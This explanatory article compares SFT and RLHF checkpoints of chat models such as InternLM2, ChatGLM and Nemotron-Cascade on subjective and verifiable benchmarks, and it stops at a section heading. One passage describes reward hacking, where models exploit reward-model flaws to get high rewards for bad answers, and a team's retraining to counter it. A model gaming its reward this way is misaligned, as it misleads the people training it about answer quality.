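# Whether RLHF after supervised fine-tuning improves chat models' subjective alignment scores

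## How chat models are fine-tuned and how subjective scores are made

Developers usually fine-tune a chat model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it on people's choices between answers. The model saved after the first stage is called the SFT checkpoint. When developers release both checkpoints, the one with RLHF nearly always scores higher on benchmarks where a person or another model judges open-ended answers. Hardly anyone disputes this increase, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some hold that RLHF makes a model better aligned, meaning that it does more of what its users want. Others think better example answers would have raised the scores as much without RLHF, and still others suspect that judges are rewarding style, such as longer answers with more headings. The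 scores alone can't settle this, because RLHF trains a model to write answers that raters prefer, and the benchmarks measure how much a rater likes its answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), shows a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The completion gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

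SFT continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers attached. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its example answer, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. If $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

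A token to which the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training pushes hardest on the tokens with the lowest probability. Developers usually mask the prompt and sum the loss over only the answer. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on post-training explains that masking makes the model learn to write responses rather than prompts.

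This loss compares the model's predictions with one particular answer, token by token, so a different answer of equal quality earns no credit. It also includes no examples of answers to avoid.

The example answers can come from people or from a stronger model, known as a teacher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts for SFT. Lambert puts a good present-day SFT set at around a million prompts, and strong models now write most of the answers. InstructGPT's SFT model began to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss above, but the team trained it for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. They then used a reward model (explained next) to pick the final SFT checkpoint, so in any before-and-after comparison using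 InstructGPT, human preferences had already shaped the "before" model.

### The reward model

Writing an ideal answer is slow and expensive. Comparing two answers is often much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. So the next stage starts by sampling two or more answers to the same prompt, typically from the SFT checkpoint, and asking a rater which is better.

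These choices train a reward model. The usual design takes a language model, removes its output layer and adds one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for the whole answer. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

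The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only when compared with another answer's reward.

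Training then looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. The InstructGPT labelers produced pairs faster by ranking four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together in a single training step.

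The formula uses one scale of quality for all raters, but raters differ in expertise, attention and values, as Liu and colleagues stress. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward is also a single number, which rises whether a rater chose an answer because it was correct or because it sounded friendly, and the formula does not distinguish between these reasons.

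### RLHF and DPO

With the reward model fixed, RLHF trains the chat model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Term by term:

- $x\sim D$ is a prompt from a collection. It needs no example answer and no label. InstructGPT used about 31,000 such prompts.
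- $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is an answer that the current model writes itself. SFT trains on somebody else's text, while RLHF acts on the model's own, mistakes included.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the finished answer.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. It averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the SFT checkpoint contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69.
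- $\beta$ sets the price of moving. At zero the model chases reward alone, and at a very high value it stays where SFT left it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing the chat model as it moves away from its starting point. The reward model's scores become unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the chat model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The traditional algorithm for maximizing reward under this penalty is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The training objective for InstructGPT's main models also included a term for next-token prediction on pretraining text, because RLHF had hurt performance on some standard language tests.

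The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the SFT checkpoint gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal RLHF model then gives the higher-reward answer $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the other. So in theory RLHF reweights answers that the SFT checkpoint could already produce. This can still change the model's answers a lot, because a language model gives almost every string some small probability, and a low $\beta$ can make a rare answer common.

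Rafailov and colleagues turned this solution into a simpler training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). They solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the chat model itself. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the model's own probabilities imply. The DPO loss is then the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r$:

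$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The chat model learns from a fixed set of pairs, which another model may have written. It writes no answers during training, and DPO needs no separate reward model. If the SFT checkpoint that generated the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first use SFT on the preferred answers to create a reference model.

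### What reports mean by "RLHF"

DPO does not use reinforcement learning, but developers' reports often call it RLHF anyway. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT came out, people used "RLHF" to mean everything that happens to a model after pretraining. "Preference training" is a safer name for the wider class, which includes RLHF, DPO and methods in which an AI supplies the preferences. In Constitutional AI, an influential example of the last kind, a model uses written principles to choose between two answers. The mathematics is the same as with human preferences, but how well the AI's preferences match human ones is a separate question.

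Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards instead uses a program to check the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The reward is often 1 or 0, so nobody has to estimate a hidden scale of quality from noisy choices. According to Liu and colleagues, the difficulty is that correct answers may be rare, which gives the model little to learn from. These checks also don't directly measure tone or helpfulness.

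Many recent chat models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning. Lambert's lecture gives typical prompt counts of about a million for SFT, about a million for preference training and 10,000 to 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Comparing such a finished model with its SFT checkpoint therefore measures the combined effect of the last two stages, not the effect of preference training alone.

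### From prompt to subjective score

A subjective score is a benchmark result based on a judge's opinion of open-ended answers. OpenCompass' *Subjective Evaluation Guidance*, the manual for an open-source evaluation toolkit, describes how to produce one. An evaluator prepares a list of prompts, and the model answers each one, often with some randomness in its word choice, so its answers can differ between runs. The toolkit adds each prompt and answer to a set of instructions for the judge, who writes a verdict. A script then extracts the choice or rating from each verdict and averages the results over all prompts.

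The judge can be a person. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers compared each model's answers with those of a fixed SFT model, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7. Human judgment is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks now use a strong language model as the judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the main options in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*: the model can pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, or it can grade a single answer. In either case, the evaluator can also give it a reference solution.

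| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| CompassArena | 520, in Chinese | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 750 | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Win rate |
| LMArena | Visitors' own | The visitors | Elo rating |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | GPT-4 | Mean rating out of 10 |
| AlignBench | 683, in Chinese | GPT-4 | Mean rating from 1 to 10 |
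| IFEval | 541 | None (a program checks) | Accuracy |

A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed opponent. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains how AlpacaEval 2 calculates it from probabilities. For each prompt, the judge sees the tested model's answer and one from GPT-4 Turbo, in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities times 100. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three prompts give a win rate of 50, which is also what GPT-4 Turbo scores against itself. A length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The benchmark's 805 prompts resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. With that many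 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points for plain wins and losses near 50%. The first AlpacaEval used a much older opponent, text-davinci-003, according to *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), so its win rates are not comparable with AlpacaEval 2's.

CompassArena works in much the same way, using Chinese questions about knowledge, language, mathematics, reasoning and creative writing. Its judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. OpenCompass lists CompassArena as an internal dataset, which makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

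Arena-Hard tests models on difficult requests. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* presents the pipeline behind it, which uses language models to pick challenging prompts from large collections of real conversations without human involvement. In the original version, a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with one from an early GPT-4 model and gave one of five verdicts, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. Version 2 has newer judges, 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. As with AlpacaEval, a score is hard to interpret without its version number.

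LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, is a public website with no fixed prompts or opponent. A visitor types anything, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before seeing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. This conversion uses the Bradley–Terry curve again, so a reward gap of 1 is equivalent to an Elo gap of about 174 points, since both predict a 73% preference. Liu and colleagues point out this overlap between training and evaluation. A reward model in effect predicts the kind of vote that LMArena counts, though the raters and prompts may differ.

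The remaining two benchmarks use ratings. MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, from roleplay to coding, and every question has a follow-up that depends on the first reply. One question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge grades each turn out of 10, and the score is the average over all 160 turns. Ratings take less work than comparisons when there are many models to test, but Zheng and colleagues warn that ratings may miss subtle differences between two models and may shift more when the judge changes.

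*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) gives the judge a reference answer to each question to help keep scores consistent. GPT-4 drafted the references, and human annotators corrected them, using web searches for questions that depend on factual knowledge. The judge is told that the reference deserves an 8. It then comments on several aspects of the model's answer, which vary with the type of question, before giving a final rating. The team made the benchmark harder by discarding the half of the candidate questions on which three existing models had scored best. OpenCompass' example configuration replaces the original judge with CritiqueLLM, and AlignBench scores from different judges are not on the same scale.

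### Verifiable tests

A verifiable test is scored by a rule or a known answer rather than by opinion. Examples include multiple-choice exams and programming tasks with unit tests. The closest such test to the benchmarks above is IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. Its prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing entirely in lower case or including a certain keyword. Prompt-level accuracy gives credit only if the answer follows every instruction in the prompt, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. An answer that follows one of two instructions therefore scores 0 at the prompt level and one half at the instruction level. Each measure has a strict form and a loose form, which allows trivial departures such as an introductory line before the answer.

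Subjective and verifiable tests differ in how replies are scored, not in the questions. One MT-Bench item defines $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, which is 0. A verifiable test would accept only 0. In MT-Bench, a judge grades the whole reply, so the explanation and layout can also affect the score. IFEval has the opposite limitation, because a nonsensical reply passes an instruction to write in lower case if it contains no capitals.

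## The view that RLHF improves alignment beyond supervised fine-tuning

Supporters of RLHF largely accept the rise in subjective scores as a real improvement in alignment. They think a chat model can improve only so much by imitating example answers, and that training on preferences then makes it more helpful, more accurate and safer. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) makes this case in describing how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. It argues that people find it easier to judge answers than to write them, that preferences show a model what to avoid as well as what to copy, and that RLHF corrects the model on answers it has written itself.

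### Judging is easier than writing

An SFT model imitates its example answers, so their quality limits what it can learn. Hou and colleagues argue that this becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because a strong model can learn only from very good answers, which are expensive to collect. Choosing between two answers stays practical for longer, since someone who could never write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better. In principle, a reward model trained on such choices could help a chat model write sonnets that none of its raters could have written.

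RLHF can only improve alignment if the reward model is right often enough. ChatGLM's larger reward model (32 billion parameters) matched human preferences on 65% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a reward this noisy can improve a model, because random errors largely cancel out over many thousands of answers, but consistent errors, such as scoring long answers too highly, add up.

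Judging also loses its advantage when checking an answer takes about as much skill as producing it. Hou and colleagues say their reward model had trouble spotting errors in code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar problem that NVIDIA's developers had with mathematics. An early RLHF run that included mathematics prompts lowered their model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%. They then removed mathematics and competitive programming from RLHF and left both to later training with automatic checks.

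### Preferences include negative feedback

The SFT loss doesn't distinguish a serious error from a harmless rewording, but preferences can single out the error. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that NVIDIA used, makes this easy to see. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and each answer's training signal is its reward relative to the group:

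$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their signals are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. If all four earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from that prompt. Hou and colleagues used PPO, but for the same reason they discarded prompts on which ChatGLM's answers all received similar rewards.

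Some developers use only the positive half of this feedback. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates several answers, the reward model picks the best ones, and the developers run ordinary SFT on them. Unlike DPO, this method does not use the rejected answers in training.

### The model learns from its own answers

SFT trains a model on text it didn't write, but in use the model has to continue its own text, which may already contain mistakes or repetition. Example answers rarely show how to recover from these. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, so its usual faults appear during training and lower its reward.

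For example, the Nemotron-Cascade reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before giving a final answer, were verbose and repetitive after SFT. During RLHF, NVIDIA's reward model normally scored only the final answer. If a model didn't finish its reasoning within about 12,000 tokens, the reward model scored the unfinished text instead, usually giving it a low score. The models became more concise as training went on.

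DPO on a fixed set of pairs lacks this kind of practice, so Hou and colleagues expected PPO to do somewhat better. But practice also lets a model exploit flaws in the reward model to get high rewards for bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe in *InternLM2 Technical Report* how they dealt with this in InternLM2, a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. They ran three rounds of RLHF and looked for new tricks after each one. For each trick they found, they built preference pairs that showed it, using answers from early and late in the round, and retrained the reward model. Between 20 and 100 pairs were usually enough to stop a trick.

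### How style fits into this view

Cai and colleagues introduce RLHF as a remedy for "answer styles" that may not match human preferences. Supporters of RLHF can therefore accept that it changes style, since a clear layout or a friendlier tone may be part of what users want. Their view would be hard to defend if judges preferred answers that were no more useful, or that did less of what the user had asked for. A good study would therefore run both verifiable and subjective tests on two checkpoints that differ only in RLHF.

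### Early comparisons, 2022 to 2024

In OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022, labelers preferred the answers of models trained with PPO to those of SFT models. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, which makes it less likely that the models had merely learned the tastes of a few people. The models in this early work were far weaker than today's, but the same pattern has recurred repeatedly since.

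Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, found much the same with Alibaba's Qwen-14B. They used RLHF because they thought SFT might limit a model's creativity and ability to generalize, and because SFT models tend to overfit. Their test used 300 Chinese instructions on knowledge, language, creative writing, coding and mathematics. Three annotators ranked the models' answers to each instruction by overall quality, including helpfulness and validity. The RLHF version of Qwen-14B did much better against GPT-3.5 than the SFT version, though not as well as GPT-4. An overall ranking can't show whether the annotators were responding to better content or better presentation.

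Bai and colleagues also published a result that supports retraining the reward model as the chat model changes. Their reward model predicted people's choices 74.8% of the time on answers from models without RLHF, but 69.7% of the time on a set that included answers from models with RLHF.

Hou and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown for ChatGLM-32B. They collected 400 Chinese instructions, 50 for each of eight tasks, and had two people compare the SFT and PPO models' answers to each. The evaluators were free to declare ties, so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

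| Task | PPO wins (%) | Ties (%) | SFT wins (%) | PPO lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40 | 52 | 8 | 32 |
| Role-play | 42 | 42 | 16 | 26 |
| Knowledge | 36 | 50 | 14 | 22 |
| Programming | 22 | 72 | 6 | 16 |
| Semantic extraction | 30 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Multilingual | 32 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| Logic | 20 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 70 | 14 | 2 |
| Overall | 30 | 55 | 15 | 15 |

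The PPO model won twice as often as the SFT model, but most comparisons were ties. With 50 instructions per task, each lead has a standard error of roughly 7 to 11 points. The leads in creative writing, role-play, knowledge and programming are fairly secure, while the other four could be noise. The programming lead is weaker evidence of coding ability than it appears, because many of the instructions asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up the Anaconda software on Linux, and did not test whether the model could write working code.

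Results were similar on AlignBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 32B model's score rose from 6.37 after SFT to 6.68 with DPO and 6.75 with PPO. PPO raised the rating for open-ended questions from 7.13 to 8.18, while mathematics barely changed (5.87 to 5.85) and professional knowledge fell from 7.47 to 7.27. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences lean more towards style and formatting than towards deep reasoning. They also concede that longer answers may explain part of the gain in creative writing, even though they had balanced the preference data for length.

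RLHF also made some behavior worse. After SFT, the model introduced itself as ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other software reads. Raters comparing two ordinary replies would seldom notice such things, so the reward model had little chance to learn them. To counter this, Hou and colleagues mixed a small amount of SFT into the RLHF stage, using example answers for the affected tasks.

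### InternLM2

InternLM2 allows a fuller comparison because Cai and colleagues released the checkpoints from before and after RLHF and tested both on about 30 benchmarks. SFT used 10 million examples. The reward model was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs on subjects from poetry to mathematics, with a different instruction for each kind of preference. PPO used about 200,000 prompts and, as with InstructGPT, included some next-token training on pretraining text.

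On all four subjective benchmarks, the RLHF models scored higher:

| Benchmark | 7B SFT | 7B RLHF | 20B SFT | 20B RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| CompassArena (win rate) | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| AlignBench (out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

For the 20B model, the AlpacaEval win rate almost tripled and the CompassArena win rate doubled. Neither gain is plausibly noise, since the benchmarks have 805 and 520 prompts. RLHF also mattered more than size, as the 7B model with RLHF beat the 20B SFT model on every row of the table, although the 20B SFT model was stronger in knowledge and mathematics.

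The verifiable and other automatically scored tests look very different:

| Test | What it covers | 7B SFT | 7B RLHF | 20B SFT | 20B RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in English | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 60.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 51.4 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 68.8 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
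| MATH | Competition mathematics | 23.2 | 23.6 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 61.6 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 47.5 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| CIBench | Data analysis with code | 39.9 | 48.9 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| LongBench | Long documents | 48.1 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

The 20B model's overall scores changed by no more than 2.5 points after RLHF on all the tests that Cai and colleagues ran except CIBench and IFEval. They conclude that RLHF had little impact on exam performance and that the SFT and RLHF models are similar at reasoning.

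The contrast is sharpest for knowledge. After RLHF, the 20B model's knowledge rating from AlignBench's judge rose from 6.41 to 8.02, while its MMLU score stayed at 66.5 and its TriviaQA score fell from 55.5 to 53.9. Its score on C-Eval, arguably a closer match because AlignBench is in Chinese, also fell slightly. So the higher rating almost certainly doesn't mean that the model knew more. Supporters of RLHF can reply that it was never supposed to add facts, and that the model may have become better at explaining the facts it had. Multiple-choice exams would miss that improvement, but they also can't distinguish a better explanation from one that only looks better.

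The 20B model's scores rose by more than a point in all eight of AlignBench's categories, whereas ChatGLM's gains were mostly limited to tasks like creative writing. Language rose most, from 5.34 to 7.65. Mathematics rose from 4.28 to 5.38 and reasoning from 4.35 to 5.76, while scores on the verifiable mathematics tests changed by between −2.1 and +2.5 points. The rise in every category might mean that the model had become more helpful in general, or that all its answers had picked up some feature that raised the judge's scores.

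CIBench is the best evidence in this set that RLHF improved more than presentation. It tests multi-step data analysis in a Jupyter notebook, using common Python libraries such as Pandas. Both model sizes gained 9.0 points. The 7B model gained most on the Chinese tasks, where its score rose from 27.8 to 40.7. Cai and colleagues don't explain the gain, but the reward model's training data included coding and formatted output.

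LongBench scores, by contrast, fell by 2.0 points for both model sizes, mostly because of the code tasks. The 20B model's score on those tasks fell from 40.4 to 32.6, and the 7B model's from 43.5 to 36.4. Scores for question answering over several documents also fell by about 2 points for both models. Performance on code over long documents got worse while code for data analysis improved, which suggests that RLHF did not make the models uniformly better or worse at programming.

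The drop on IFEval is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that RLHF improves alignment, because following instructions is a large part of what people mean by alignment. The 20B model fell 6.5 points, from 48.7 to 42.2. With 541 prompts, that is about twice the standard error of such a difference, so the drop is probably real. The 7B model's drop of 2.6 points could easily be chance. Cai and colleagues praise InternLM2's IFEval performance relative to models of similar size, but they quote the SFT models' scores, 48.5 and 48.7, and do not discuss the drop. The 20B RLHF model scores lowest of the five chat models of its size in their table, just below Baichuan2-13B at 42.5.

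### Nemotron-Cascade

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, released in December 2025, provide a more recent comparison. RLHF came directly after SFT, so comparing the two checkpoints isolates its effect. The reward model had 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 preference pairs, some from public human judgments and some that the team generated with other models. NVIDIA used no KL penalty.

| Benchmark | 8B SFT | 8B RLHF | 14B SFT | 14B RLHF |
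|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (subjective) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |
| IFBench (newer instruction types) | 23.2 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 38.8 |

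These are the dedicated reasoning versions. A third model, which can also answer without a reasoning step, showed the same pattern. It gained 20.1 points on Arena-Hard and lost 20.7 on IFEval.

The programming gains are striking because the RLHF prompts contained no competitive programming. NVIDIA attributes the gains to RLHF reducing verbosity and repetition. In the team's stage-by-stage comparison of the third model, RLHF sharply reduced the number of reasoning tokens used on LiveCodeBench, while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. The evaluations stopped each answer at about 64,000 tokens, so a more concise model can finish more of its solutions. This benefits users and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But the model may not have become a better programmer, and a model whose SFT checkpoint was already concise might gain much less.

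The losses on IFEval are far larger than InternLM2's. NVIDIA's team mainly attributes them to overlap between the RLHF prompts and IFEval's prompts, so RLHF presumably changed the models' behavior on the kind of request that IFEval contains. They add that the reward model rewarded qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. Scores on IFBench, which checks different types of instruction, rose slightly, so the models had not lost the ability to follow instructions altogether.

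The conflict also appeared in reverse when NVIDIA next trained the models on instructions that a program could check. When the program's result was the only reward, the models' Arena-Hard scores fell, since a badly written summary can still meet a 300-word limit. The team therefore combined the program's result with the reward model's score, which raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 45.5 to 83.3 but lowered its Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points. Most of the damage that RLHF had done could evidently be repaired, but this required a second kind of reward.

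NVIDIA has released the intermediate checkpoints of one 8B model, so outsiders can run their own comparisons. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, follows that model through seven stages from pretraining to software-engineering training.

### Comparisons from 2026

Pure comparisons of SFT with SFT plus preference training have become harder to find, since many developers now run reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards between the two stages. NVIDIA moved RLHF to the end of reinforcement learning for a later model, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two open models whose preference training also began from checkpoints already trained with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is unusual among fully open models in having published scores for each stage.

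Academic studies often have a similar problem. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), every preference method tested improved on the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Meta had already trained that model on preferences, so the result shows that additional preference training can raise subjective scores, but it doesn't measure the gain over SFT alone.

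One small study measures the effect of adding preference training after SFT, with mixed results. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) covers several teams that built SFT and preference data and compared the resulting models. One team's SFT model beat the baseline model on 64% of the team's own 50 prompts and lost on 2%. Adding DPO made almost no further difference. The DPO model beat the SFT model in 12% of comparisons and lost in 10%, and the rest were ties or cases in which both failed. On 100 prompts from other teams, it won 9% and lost 11%. A second team's DPO model did better, winning 40% and losing 22% on other teams' prompts. So preference training doesn't always raise subjective scores, and the data seem to matter a good deal.

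The clearest recent before-and-after figures for a large model come from *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper that describes a public training recipe for a model with 106 billion parameters. After SFT, the model went through six stages of reinforcement learning in reasoning, coding, following instructions, general tool use, software tasks and web search. RLHF came last because Chang and colleagues consider its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to keep the model's exposure to it short. They had also noticed that answers grew longer during the earlier stages without becoming much more useful, and that none of those stages checked answers for harmful content.

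They took their reward model from an open project instead of collecting new human judgments, and cut the reward for overlong answers. The results, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and an early GPT-4 model as the opponent, were:

| Arena-Hard v2 | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 | +14.41 |
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 | +5.99 |

Chance alone would not easily produce gains this large with 250 and 500 prompts. The verifiable tests that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0. Instruction following showed no sign of the collapse that NVIDIA saw, and the finished model scored 95.4 on IFEval.

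Chang and colleagues achieved this stability only after trying other sets of prompts. With unfiltered prompts from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the model got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, it got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions, apparently because the reward model could not score the answers reliably. The final run used 75,815 prompts from the first dataset, after the team had filtered out faulty examples. The published results therefore come from a team that chose its prompts carefully and checked for lost capabilities, and a typical first attempt would probably do worse.

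Rufus-Air is also not a pure comparison with SFT, because RLHF came after six stages of other reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues give no Arena-Hard scores for the SFT checkpoint, so we don't know what effect RLHF would have had straight after SFT. Even after its large gain, the model scored 53.0 on creative writing, below the 60.3 of GLM-4.5-Air, another chat model built on the same pretrained model.

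## The view that good supervised data is enough

Other researchers accept that scores usually rise after RLHF but doubt that preference data is needed to raise them. They argue that a pretrained model already has the knowledge it needs to answer well, that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to answer in, and that a fairly small set of well-chosen examples can teach that style. If all this is right, RLHF should add little to a model that has had good SFT, and a large gain from RLHF would suggest that the SFT was poor.

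*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) calls the idea behind the first two premises the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A pretrained model has seen questions followed by jokes, more questions and careful answers, and can continue a question in any of these ways. On this hypothesis, alignment gets it to choose the careful answer. InternLM2's results fit the idea fairly well, since its exam scores barely changed after RLHF while its subjective scores rose.

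The view is only that SFT could have produced the same subjective scores, whether or not higher scores mean better answers.

### A thousand examples

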